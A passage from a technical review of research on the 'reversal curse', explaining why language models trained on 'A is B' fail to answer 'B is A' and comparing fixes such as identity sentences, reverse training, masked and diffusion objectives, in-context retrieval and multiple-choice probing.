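Ma and colleagues then tried the idea on Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model with about a billion parameters. They made up 100 couples by pairing real names at random. After fine-tuning on forward facts alone, the model got almost no reverse questions right. Adding the plain identity sentences from the theorem did not help. A reworded version did, with three kinds of training example for each couple:

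- "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times
- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice"
- "The name of Bob is Bob"

After this training, the model correctly completed "The wife of Bob is" for about 50 percent of the couples. A test with parents and children gave a similar result. Ma and colleagues give the success rate as 40 percent in the abstract of the conference version.

The model did worse with longer names. It reached nearly 100 percent when the "names" were one-token numbers, such as "34", but only about 10 percent with three-token names, such as "Catalina". The 50 percent figure is for two-token names.

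Results also varied with weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step and is known to favour a small nuclear norm. Accuracy was 12 percent at a weight decay of 0.15, 55 percent at 0.30 and 33 percent at 0.45. The theory fits the improvement at moderate values but doesn't explain the later decline. The researchers searched for the best settings and kept all the examples about a couple in the same training batch, so 50 percent is closer to a best case than to a typical result.

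One common mistake was to copy the name in the prompt, as in "The wife of Bob is Bob". The training data reinforces copying because repeating the name after "wife of" gives the right answer for "The wife of Alice's husband". Within a few training steps, the model copied almost every time. The rate then dropped to about 10 percent by step 200 and slowly rose again as copying competed with the correct answer.

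Ma and colleagues say the identity sentences add no new information about how the people are related. This is correct for a reader who knows what the words mean and assumes that each person has only one spouse. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" is true of any woman with a husband, and it does not mention Bob. The equivalent sentence about parents and children is not always true, because a child usually has two parents and a parent may have several children.

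Though the sentence is a truism, training on it requires the model to predict "Alice" after "wife". A model that has learned who Alice's husband is may represent "Alice's husband" in much the same way as "Bob". To the extent that it does, the sentence trains the link from Bob to Alice, which is the reversed fact in other words. Ma and colleagues' own proof supports this reading. It shows that their task is equivalent to one in which "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, the model learns that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice, and it has to extend this to "Bob".

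When Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models to fill in hidden words, accuracy on reverse questions dropped to zero if the source was never one of the words the models had to predict.

The Llama experiment shows that a model can learn to answer a reverse question without training on any sentence that puts Bob before Alice. It is weaker evidence that a preference for simple weights is enough, because training on the plain identity sentences, which give less help, did not work. Each couple in the test also appears to have had its own identity sentences in the training data, so the result does not show that the model learned a general rule it could apply to a new couple.

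### The binding hypothesis

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that the reversal curse comes from how models represent people and things. They first replaced names with vectors, giving each person and each relation its own single vector, which the model could adjust during training. Each fact was a sequence of these vectors.

Wang and Sun trained ordinary transformers on six pairs of inverse relations. The training data gave all the facts about one group of people in both directions, and each fact about a second group in only one. They then tested the models on the missing directions. They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of scores of 1 when the model ranks the right answer first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on. With between 2,500 and 100,000 people in the first group, the average was between 0.81 and 0.98. Even models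 with a single layer did this well.

A transformer can therefore learn to reverse facts under some conditions, though Zhu and colleagues' proof might seem to rule this out. Wang and Sun's set-up differs from Zhu and colleagues' in several ways. The relation can affect the answer, and there are thousands of examples of reversal instead of 140. Each person also takes part in several relations, so most people are sometimes the input and sometimes the answer. The model also appears to use the same vectors for reading people and for predicting them, so training on Bob as an answer also changes Bob as an input. Wang and Sun varied only the number of people and layers, so their experiment does not show which of the other differences matters most.

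In the next experiment, each person had a name of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, and ten people shared each token. After ordinary next-token training, models of every depth got 0.0 percent of the reverse questions right.

Wang and Sun propose two causes, the main one being that the model represents the same person inconsistently. When Bob is in the question, the early layers combine the tokens of his name into a representation of him, but when he is the answer, the later layers build a representation suited to producing his name. Nothing in the network's design makes the two match, so what the model learns about Bob in one role is not available in the other. Wang and Sun see this as a case of the binding problem, the question in neuroscience and cognitive science of how a brain combines scattered information into one concept. A similar mismatch may affect the bridge entity in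 two-hop questions.

The other proposed cause is that people with similar names get in each other's way during training. Let a and b be the model's representations of two people, and α and β the activity of the neurons that produce them. When the model trains on both people in one step, a changes by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

The first term improves a. The second is a side effect of training on b, and it disappears only if the two people activate different neurons. Names that share tokens tend to activate some of the same neurons.

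To test the idea, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts a representation of the answer instead of its tokens. The model is a version of Yann LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture. The same layers encode "Bob" both when it appears in a question and when it is the correct answer. Training moves the model's prediction toward the encoding of the correct answer and away from the encodings of other people. Bob therefore has the same representation as input and as answer.

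This model could reverse facts. The smallest version, with one layer for reading names and one for relating them, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.86. With three and 18 layers respectively, the score fell to 0.23, which fits the idea that interference builds up with depth. The model also did worse when more people shared each token. Widening the network helped a little, and adding a memory layer that in effect gave each name its own slot helped much more. The same memory layer did not help an ordinary next-token model, which suggests that inconsistent representations are the bigger obstacle.

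Wang and Sun call this the first design to break the reversal curse without specially altered data or a model that can look ahead in the text, but they also say it is far from a general solution. The designer has to know in advance where in the network each concept will appear, and the memory layer treats every name as referring to a different thing, so synonyms would cause problems. The experiments also scored the model by which representation its prediction was closest to, not by whether it could write the answer.

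Wang and Sun give an example of what reversal would make possible. They trained models on statements such as "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z". To store the conclusion that Z equals 8, a model has to get from "X plus Y" back to Z. Their design could do this and chain such steps. On problems with up to about 6,500 facts, it outperformed o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of the time, which had all the facts in their prompts. Ordinary transformers trained on the same facts failed.

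### Earlier evidence from fact editing

Earlier work on how networks store facts also suggests that they store the two directions separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that certain layers of a transformer work like a table of keys and values. A key responds to a pattern in the input, and its value makes the tokens that usually follow that pattern more likely. On this view, "Alice's husband" and "Bob's wife" activate different keys, and storing "Bob" under one does not store "Alice" under the other. Results from methods that edit facts by changing a small number of weights fit this view. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) made edits such as turning Paris into the capital of England, and they later extended their tests to newer models. With an editing method called ROME, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer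 98.7 percent of the time in the edited direction and 0.2 percent in reverse. The test is hard because the model has already learned that the capital of England is London, and even with the new fact in its prompt it gave the new reverse answer only 52 percent of the time. Such edits are also designed to change one association, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary training on many examples.

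### How far the explanations reach

The weight-update account explains the most basic finding, that training on one order of a fact leaves the other unchanged. Strictly, it applies only when a model uses separate weights to read a name and to predict it. Ma and colleagues show that the failure can persist when the model uses the same weights for both, as long as nothing in the training data makes it simpler to store both directions together.

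The binding hypothesis better explains why practice in both directions did not help Allen-Zhu and Li's models reverse other facts. If the models had no stable representation of a person across both roles, they had nothing to apply a reversal rule to. The hypothesis may also explain why Llama did so much worse with longer names, since the model had to assemble each one from several tokens.

The two accounts overlap more than the papers suggest. The separate row and column for Bob in the toy model are a simple case of what Wang and Sun call inconsistency. Identity sentences such as "The name of Bob is Bob" train a model to connect Bob as an input with Bob as a predicted output, so they may work partly by binding the two.

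Neither account shows that next-token training always fails. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on the relationships in 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, the data listed the parents' sons and daughters but not who each person's father and mother were. All 27 models learned the training data perfectly. Those with a weight decay below 1 could not work out the missing parents, but with stronger weight decay, some models got nearly all of them right.

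In the models that could reverse facts, each relation behaved like a matrix that scores pairs of people, and the transpose of the "husband" matrix was a good approximation of the "wife" matrix. When Kim and colleagues edited these models to change who a person's husband was, the reverse fact and the father of the children usually changed too. Such edits almost never carried over in the models that could not reverse facts.

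These models used ordinary training and multi-token names, the conditions under which Wang and Sun's models scored zero. But the task was easier in some ways. Family members shared a surname, so the question already contained part of the answer, and the model could combine several other facts to identify a missing parent. Kim and colleagues do not know whether large pretrained models contain the same structure.

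There are also reasons to doubt that the proofs apply to large models. They cover models with at most one layer, and they assume that the vectors for different names barely overlap. That assumption can matter, because in a related test of two-hop reasoning, Zhu and colleagues found that the failure disappeared when the names in each chain of facts shared a token. A large model has also been trained on a vast number of facts in both orders before a new one is introduced, which could in principle give it a representation like the one in Kim and colleagues' successful models. The Llama experiment is the most direct check so far of whether such a proof applies to a large model, and in it the plain identity sentences had no effect, although they work in the theorem.

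## Can a different way of training remove the failure?

A model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" gets no practice at predicting "Alice" from text about Bob. Some researchers have tried to supply that practice by rewriting the training text so that Bob also comes before Alice, while others keep the text and change which words the model has to predict. Either approach can raise accuracy on reverse questions from zero to nearly 100 percent in small experiments. Results on real text are weaker, and we can't tell from a high score whether the model has connected the two directions or learned a second fact.

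### Training on reversed text

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. They did not change the network or the next-token loss. The model reads the backward text, which they compare to a second language, from left to right like any other text.

A shortened version of their example is "Cruise was born in Syracuse, New York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Reversed word by word, it becomes "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to York New Syracuse in born was Cruise". The model now has to predict "Cruise" from text that mentions his mother, as in a reverse question, but her name is backwards too. Golovneva and colleagues therefore also used software to find names and keep their words in order, which gives "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse, New York in born was Cruise". Another version, which doesn't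 need this software, cuts the text into short segments at random and reverses their order, but keeps the words within each segment in order.

The researchers first tried this on made-up names paired at random. The training data included every pair in one order and half of the pairs in the opposite order too. The test covered the reversed pairs that were left out. Ordinary training scored zero. Word-by-word reversal scored 95.8 percent when names had two words, but 16.9 percent with three words and 2.0 percent with five. Reversal that kept the names intact scored 100 percent at every length. Reversing the order of random segments did too, provided the segments could be at least as long as a name.

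On Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, a model trained on reversed biographies with names kept intact could produce 99 percent of people's full names from their six attributes, compared with none after ordinary training. It still named nobody when given only a date of birth. The name comes after all the attributes in a reversed biography, so the model apparently links it to the whole set rather than to each one.

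To account for the extra computation that reverse training needs, Golovneva and colleagues compared models with 1.4 billion parameters, pretrained on real text. The reverse-trained models were trained on one trillion tokens in each direction. One ordinary model was trained on two trillion tokens forwards, which took the same computation but used twice as much text. Another was trained on the same one trillion tokens, forwards only. The researchers then asked the models about real celebrities and their parents, and counted a success if any of ten answers contained the right name.

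| Pretraining | Parent of a celebrity (%) | Celebrity child of a parent (%) | Average on nine standard tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same computation | 3.9 | 3.9 | 49.4 |
| Ordinary, same text | 2.7 | 3.2 | 47.5 |
| Reversed, some names intact | 3.8 | 10.4 | 47.6 |
| Reversed in random segments | 4.5 | 6.6 | 48.8 |

Finding names takes a lot of computation, so the third model had intact names in only 5 percent of its reversed text. All the celebrity scores are low, as expected for small models without fine-tuning, but the gain in the harder direction is clear. Ma and colleagues, who use identity sentences instead of reversed text, object that methods like this change training so much that they can harm performance. In this test, reverse training harmed performance only when computation, rather than text, was the limit. It did slightly better than ordinary training on the same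 text, but slightly worse than ordinary training with the same computation, because half of that computation went on text the model had already been trained on.

Fine-tuning on invented celebrities gave much higher scores. When Llama-2 7B had to supply a name, it got none of the reverse questions right after standard training and 99 percent right after training on text reversed in random segments. When it had to supply a description, random segments raised accuracy from 4 to 70 percent. Reversal that kept only names intact raised it to just 6 percent, since that method still scrambled the descriptions the model had to produce.

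Reverse training thus gives the model each fact in both orders, and the model has to carry the backward version over into normal English. That is a real achievement, but it is different from working out the reverse of a fact seen in only one order. Pretraining on reversed text also didn't give the models a clear general skill at reversing facts. When the researchers later taught new facts with intact-name reversal, the reverse-pretrained model named the right person 78 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the ordinary model pretrained with the same computation and 67 percent for the one pretrained on the same text. A less artificial way to add reversed facts is to have a model write out inferences from its training text and then train on those.

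### One probability, many orders

Instead of rewriting the text, a training program can make the model predict its words in other orders. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, explain why this should help. The probability of a two-word text can be split up, or factorized, in two ways:

P(Alice, Bob) = P(Alice) × P(Bob | Alice) = P(Bob) × P(Alice | Bob)

The words stay in the same positions in the text, and only the order in which the model predicts them changes. If the probabilities are consistent, the product of the conditional probabilities must be the same for both orders, but next-token training fits only the left-to-right order.

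Suppose the training data consists of "Alice Bob" and "Carol Dan", equally often. A model that has learned this data perfectly gives Alice a probability of ½ as the first word and Bob a probability of 1 after Alice. Since half of the texts end in Bob, P(Alice | Bob) must be (½ × 1) ÷ ½, which is 1. The forward probabilities determine the reverse answer, but the model doesn't do this calculation when it reads "Bob".

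A text of D tokens has D! possible orders (D × (D − 1) × … × 1), so the five tokens of "Alice's husband is Bob" can be arranged in 120 ways. Reversing every token adds only one of these orders to the training data, and it is the wrong one for a name of several tokens because it also reverses the name, which the model has to produce forwards. This explains Golovneva and colleagues' results with longer names.

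The same reasoning shows a weakness in masked language modelling, the method used to train BERT, a 2018 Google model. The training program hides some words in each text, and the model fills them in from the words on both sides. BERT's program hides a fixed share, usually 15 percent, so part of a long name tends to stay visible and the model gets little practice at producing the whole name. Kitouni and colleagues instead drew the share at random between 0 and 100 percent for each text, which amounts to averaging over all possible orders of predicting the words.

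In a simple retrieval task with invented codes, models trained the ordinary way or with token reversal scored zero in the backward direction. Masking a fixed share of the tokens during training raised the score to 22 percent, and masking a random share raised it to 100 percent. Models trained with random-share masking also recovered 68 percent of full names from a date of birth alone. Reverse training had failed at this task, but its test used 100,000 invented people rather than 10,000.

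The gain shrank on real text. Kitouni and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia passages that named the source first. Models trained with random-share masking answered more backward questions than models trained to predict the next token (7.9 percent compared with 4.3), but fewer forward questions (11 percent compared with 14). Models also learn slowly with this method, because guessing a word from a few scattered others is harder than guessing the next one. On the biographies, backward accuracy kept rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100 percent.

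A fix can also make a model reverse relations that hold in only one direction. "Alice likes Bob", for example, does not mean that Bob likes Alice. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with one-way relations that linked three items in a chain. A model trained on text with reversed names gave the item on the wrong side 44 percent of the time. The error disappeared when the researchers put markers around the reversed text, and the model trained with random-share masking never made it.

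### The same network, trained in two ways

Such comparisons are cleaner when the network stays the same. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used GLM, a family of models that can be trained either to predict the next token or to fill in blanks. To fill in a blank, the model reconstructs a removed stretch of text word by word, using the text before and after it. They fine-tuned two GLM models on statements about the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' experiment.

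The models were trained on text that put a person's name before the description, then had to name the person from the description. With blank-filling training, the 2-billion-parameter GLM scored 88 percent and the 10-billion-parameter GLM scored 74 percent. With next-token training, both scored zero, as did Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. When the test followed the same order as the training text, scores were similar under the two methods, between 63 and 72 percent, so the next-token models had learned the facts.

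Lv and colleagues then adapted Llama to the same kind of training. Llama's tokens normally attend only to earlier tokens, so the positions of later tokens would be unfamiliar to the model. Their method, BICO, lets tokens attend in both directions during fine-tuning but treats a token five places ahead as if it were five places back. Afterwards, the model generates text in the usual way. Its accuracy on the reverse questions rose by about 70 percentage points. The researchers also report better translation from English to Chinese after fine-tuning only on Chinese to English.

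### Diffusion models

Masked diffusion models use random-share masking for the whole of training and also to write text. The best known is LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each text, the training program draws a number t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The model predicts all the hidden tokens at once, and the loss is

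L = −E[ (1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens) ]

where the sum covers the hidden positions and E is the average over texts and random choices. Dividing by t stops heavily masked texts from dominating. To answer a question, LLaDA starts with an answer made entirely of blanks, fills them all in, blanks out some of its guesses again (typically the least certain) and repeats.

Nie and colleagues asked for the line after or before a given line in 496 pairs from famous Chinese poems:

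| Model | Next line (%) | Previous line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8 | 42.4 |

"Large Language Diffusion Models" says that LLaDA beats both autoregressive models by a large margin at giving the previous line, but the margins are 8 and 4 points. LLaDA's forward and reverse scores are close together mainly because it is much worse than the other models at giving the next line. The models also trained on different data, so the test cannot isolate the effect of diffusion.

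Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and three autoregressive models on the same facts, stated in one direction. For facts about parents and children and general facts from a collection called T-REx, the diffusion models correctly answered 35 to 82 percent of reverse questions, and the autoregressive models 0 to 16 percent.

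Diffusion models can still fail badly on reversed questions. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained the diffusion model LLaDA on statements such as "A's parent is B" and then on questions with the same wording. The model answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92 percent of the time, "Who is B's child?" 47 percent and "Whose parent is B?" 25 percent. For facts about companies and their chief executives, accuracy fell from 84 percent forwards to about 0.3 percent in reverse.

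Some of this failure has little to do with direction. LLaDA also scored only 24 percent on "Whose child is A?", which gives the source and asks for the target, as the training question did. The training schedule may also have contributed. Training made three passes over the statements, where any word could be hidden, and then 50 passes over the questions, where only the answer was hidden, so most of it was on predicting the target.

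He and colleagues hide whole names at once and add reversed statements and examples of inverse relations for a few hundred pairs. This raised the score on "Who is B's child?" from 47 to 50 percent, and the reverse scores for companies to just under 3 percent. They describe the method as effective, but these gains are small.

Researchers disagree about how much computation diffusion training needs. One early estimate was that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much as next-token training to fit text equally well. Nie and colleagues reply that this measure is a poor guide to performance on tasks, and that training LLaDA took about as much computation as training an autoregressive model with the same size and data. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) adds that the estimate might reflect a need for more data rather than more computation. In its experiments, diffusion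 models could train on the same text up to 100 times with almost as much benefit as from new text, whereas earlier work had put the limit for autoregressive models at about four. LLaDA also can't use the standard shortcut of storing and reusing the computations for earlier tokens when it generates text.

*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA remained behind strong autoregressive models of its time, such as Qwen2.5, and presents a better model of the same size. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters.

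### Why masking helps with reverse questions

Masking can turn "Alice's husband is Bob" into "BLANK's husband is Bob", which trains the model to predict Alice from Bob. But in a reverse question such as "Bob's wife is BLANK", the blank comes after Bob. Jeon and colleagues point out that masking alone does not explain why training on one order should help with the other.

They look for the reason in a one-layer transformer, where the contribution of "Bob" to the score for "Alice" is a product of two numbers:

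α × Y(Alice, Bob)

Y is a table of how strongly each word the model reads supports each word it could predict, much like the matrix W in the toy model of two couples. The attention weight α is the share of the blank's attention that goes to "Bob". Most current language models encode positions relatively, by the distance between tokens. In such a model, moving "Bob" changes α but not Y.

Training the model to fill in the blank in "BLANK's husband is Bob" raises Y(Alice, Bob) and lowers the entries for every other name in Bob's column. Next-token training never changed that column in the toy model, but masking uses Bob as an input as well as a prediction target.

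The reverse question uses the same entry of Y, but the entry helps only if the blank still attends to Bob when he comes first. In RoPE, the most common relative encoding, the attention score depends on rotations whose angles grow with distance and change sign when the order is reversed. If Bob is Δ tokens away in both cases, and the network's vectors meet certain statistical conditions, the expected correlation between the two scores is at least

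the average of cos(2Δθ) over the rotation frequencies θ

With standard settings, this correlation is at least 0.337 for distances up to 50 tokens. A blank that attends strongly to Bob in one order therefore tends to do so in the other. In ALiBi, a simpler encoding, distance only adds a constant to the score, so the correlation is exactly 1.

Finally, the slope of the loss for Bob's column of Y is α(p − y), where p − y is again the predicted output minus the correct one. On both the masked sentence and the reverse question, p − y is negative for Alice and positive for all other names, so the two slopes point in broadly the same direction. A small change to the column that reduces the loss on the masked sentence therefore must also reduce it on the reverse question.

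Jeon and colleagues tested this on one-layer models trained with pairs of letters such as "d" and "D", always with the lowercase letter first. When the uppercase letter came first, the diffusion model found its partner between 34 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the length of the sequence, while an autoregressive model never did. Reverse accuracy also depended on how positions were encoded. In sequences of ten tokens, it was 99.8 percent with ALiBi, 43.1 percent with RoPE and 11.5 percent with absolute encoding, which mixes position into the stored information. Forward accuracy was above 98 percent in all three cases.

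During fine-tuning on one direction, LLaDA and Dream also showed correlated attention scores, similar slopes and a rising probability of the right reverse answer. These measurements fit the theory, but the proofs cover only one layer, and the researchers call their condition on RoPE an idealization. The theory also doesn't explain how a model learns that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", a step the letter task didn't require.

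### One fact or two?

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined what models had learned once they could answer reverse questions. They compared masked language modelling with masked fine-tuning, a method for autoregressive models taken from *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025). In masked fine-tuning, the model reads a copy of the passage with some words hidden, then has to predict the full passage token by token. For example, it might read "BLANK's husband is Bob" and then have to predict "Alice's husband is Bob". It therefore predicts "Alice" after reading "Bob", even though it can use only earlier tokens.

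The training data gave many facts in both directions and the test facts in only one. Next-token training scored close to zero on the reverse questions. The other scores were:

| Facts | Masked language modelling (%) | Masked fine-tuning (%) | Either method, source never hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

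The first row is for small models trained from scratch. The other two rows compare a version of BERT with 340 million parameters to Gemma 3 4B, an autoregressive Google model, so the differences between the methods may partly come from differences between the models.

In the last column, the training program still hid other words but never the source. Both names appeared in every example, yet the masked language model answered no reverse questions correctly. Coda-Forno and colleagues also tried the opposite, hiding the source and the relation but never the target. The model then scored zero on forward questions, even though these followed the order of the training text. In both cases, the model could produce a name only if it had been trained to predict it.

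The researchers tested whether the successful models stored one fact or two by recording the network's activity just before it answered a forward question and just before it answered the reverse. They compared the two using cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. Across 20 facts, the activity for a fact and its reverse was far apart. With masked language modelling, the two differed about as much as the activity for unrelated facts did.

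This is weaker evidence for separate storage than it may seem. The model is about to output "Bob" in one case and "Alice" in the other, so its activity would differ even if both answers came from the same stored fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues argue that if a fact is stored only once, the model's activity for its two directions should still be more similar than its activity for unrelated facts.

The two directions of a fact could also be far apart in the network's activity but linked in a regular way. To test this, the researchers subtracted the activity for each reversed fact from that for the forward fact, and trained a linear classifier to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts. If the network had a standard step from a fact to its reverse, the classifier should have detected it. After masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not tell reversals from pairs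 of unrelated facts. After masked language modelling, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same source.

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both methods probably store the two directions as separate entries. They note, however, that their classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a systematic nonlinear link remains possible. The classifier might also miss a link like the transposed matrices in Kim and colleagues' successful models, because a transpose does not add the same step to every fact.

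However, the models had learned more than a loose association between names. A model trained on "femp are more dangerous than glon" never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". The researchers accept that, judged by behaviour alone, a model trained with masked language modelling could count as having learned the reverse without being shown it.

Jeon and colleagues' analysis also fits the idea that each direction has its own entry. Their one-layer model uses the entry Y(Alice, Bob) to predict Alice from Bob, whether Bob comes before or after the blank. It uses a different entry, Y(Bob, Alice), to predict Bob from Alice, and nothing in the model makes the two entries match.

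### Architecture, objective or data?

The GLM experiment is the strongest evidence that the objective matters, because the same network failed with next-token training and succeeded with blank filling. Kitouni and colleagues also found consistent results when they tested all their objectives on one architecture. But next-token training alone doesn't cause the failure, since Golovneva and colleagues kept it and got high scores by changing the training text.

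A network that can look in both directions can still fail, as Coda-Forno and colleagues showed by training one without ever hiding the source. Architecture seems to affect how far a network generalizes from its training. With the same masked training, changing how the network encoded positions raised reverse accuracy from 12 percent to almost 100 percent.

The failure is therefore best attributed to the objective and the data, which together determine what the model has to predict. Masking is practical because it supplies the missing predictions without anyone having to identify the facts or write out their reverses. But in all the successful fixes tested here, the model had some practice at predicting the source from the target. An experiment would have to withhold that practice for the facts being tested to show that a model can derive one direction from the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues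 suggest building in a link between the two directions, for example by penalizing the model during training when its answers in the two directions disagree.

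## Is the reversed fact missing, or only hard to retrieve?

When a model cannot say who Bob is married to, its weights may contain no link from Bob to Alice, or they may contain one that the question fails to activate. The model may also have only the link from Alice to Bob but still be able to reach the answer with help, such as a list of names or the chance to write out its reasoning. An ordinary reverse question cannot distinguish these cases, because the model answers it wrongly in all of them. Researchers have therefore varied what the model sees before it answers, how it answers and, in one experiment, its internal state.

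### Reversing a fact in the prompt

Models have little trouble reversing a single fact in their prompt. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-3 could do this 97 to 100 percent of the time after seeing three worked examples, but it almost never reversed a fact learned in fine-tuning. The models can therefore work out "B is A" from "A is B", although the prompt makes this easier because it contains the answer.

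Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning and in-context learning on a larger scale. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on several sets of invented facts. They also gave the original model the same documents in its prompt, or an eighth of them when the set was very large. They scored both by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the right answer and to wrong ones, without showing it the options.

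One set of questions used Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, with three wrong names for each right one. With all the documents in its prompt, the model was almost always right on reverse questions. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model tended to choose names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description. That tendency could hide a weak link from the description to the right name, so this result alone does not show that the link was missing.

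The gap was smaller on 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the nonsense words made a long prompt harder to use. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model also did much worse at reversing those facts in context.

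Fine-tuning also did better when the facts supported each other. The researchers took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with invented ones, and wrote 2,200 short articles about it. After fine-tuning on these, the model reversed facts more often than chance, though less often than with the articles in its prompt. The researchers attribute the successful reversals to other facts that also link the two terms. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which already associates eagles with birds and helps it infer that "eagles are a type of bird."

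Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to work with information in its prompt to improve what it learned in training. They had a model rephrase and reverse each training sentence, and draw conclusions from each document with the rest of the training set in its prompt. When they added this text to the fine-tuning data, accuracy on reversed celebrity facts rose to about the level reached in context, and accuracy on the hierarchy of categories often exceeded that level.

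The instructions for rewriting sentences included examples of reversals, so the model wrote its own training text, in normal English, that stated facts in the missing order. This is a practical fix, but the model found the reversed facts by reading the original sentences, not by retrieving them from its weights. The experiments used only Gemini 1.5 Flash and a smaller version of it.

### Returning the training text to the prompt

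Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and put the original text back in the model's context when it is needed. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea from experiments on rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but hurried to the right places when they were hungry or thirsty later. Psychologists call this latent learning, which means learning something that isn't useful now but may help with a different task later.

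Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly lack this ability. They consider a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle". With that sentence in its prompt, the model can answer both "Who did Plato teach?" and "Who taught Aristotle?" Without the sentence, it can answer only the first. The model can recall the fact and can reverse it in context, but it does not combine the two abilities.

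To test this, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented entities. The training data also contained the reverse of every fact except 200, and an eighth of the training sequences gave both orders together. The models learned the forward facts and could reverse new ones in context. But they got almost none of the 200 missing reversals right, even though they had seen the other 99 percent of the facts in both directions.

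In a second version, the researchers added the relevant training document to the prompt, mixed with a few irrelevant ones, during both training and testing. The models then answered the missing reversals very well. Irrelevant documents alone did not have this effect. The models also needed practice at using the prompt, which they got from the sequences that gave both orders. Without those sequences, accuracy on the missing reversals was only about 12 percent.

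The researchers supplied the right document, and acknowledge that this avoids the difficult problem of finding it. For simple facts, an ordinary text search might be enough, since "Aristotle" finds the sentence as easily as "Plato" does. Once the sentence is in its context, the model can use it in either direction, unlike the link it learns from training on that sentence. The method's success is therefore weak evidence about whether the weights contained a reverse link, because the model no longer needed one.

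### Choosing from a list of names

Stronger evidence for a hidden reverse link seems to come from multiple-choice questions. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* reports on six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on Berglund and colleagues' celebrities. They then asked about each fact in both directions, first as an open question and then with four options in the prompt. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B:

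| Order in training | Model must give | Open question (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | Name (reverse) | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | Name | 86.1 | 31.4 |
| Description first | Description (reverse) | 4.9 | 28.1 |

The open scores measure how many of the right answer's words appeared in the reply. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would score 25 percent. In the second row, the model almost never produced the name but usually picked it from the options. The other five models had similar results, choosing the right name 65 to 75 percent of the time.

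The third row is stranger because the model did little better than guessing when it had to choose the name from four options, even though the question followed the order of the training text and the model could usually produce the name without options. For example, Llama 2 13B correctly named Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" in an open question, but picked Leona Hargrove when given four names to choose from.

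To look for an explanation, the researchers asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. Between 70 and 100 percent of these facts started with a name, depending on the model and the type of question. This happened even when the question gave a description and the names appeared only among the options. The researchers also measured how much each part of the prompt affected the answer, and names scored higher than descriptions in the middle and later layers of the network.

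This habit fits the scores in the table. A model that learned "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" can start from her name in the list, recall the film and match it to the question, but if the description came first in training, the model cannot recall the facts from the names. When asked to write a fact about "Abyssal Melodies", Llama 2 13B wrote that its composer was Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, and then chose him.

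The habit was hard to remove. Training on the description-first facts for 20 passes instead of three brought no improvement, and adding multiple-choice questions about other invented people helped only with those people. Two models with 70 billion parameters showed the same general pattern as the smaller ones. The cause is unclear, but it may be that pretraining text tends to put names first.

"Delving into the Reversal Curse" concludes from multiple-choice scores that models can understand that a name and a description refer to the same person, but lack the ability to recall backwards. The paper's own explanation supports a more modest conclusion. If the model starts from the names in the options, one reverse question becomes four forward ones, which it can answer using only the link from name to description.

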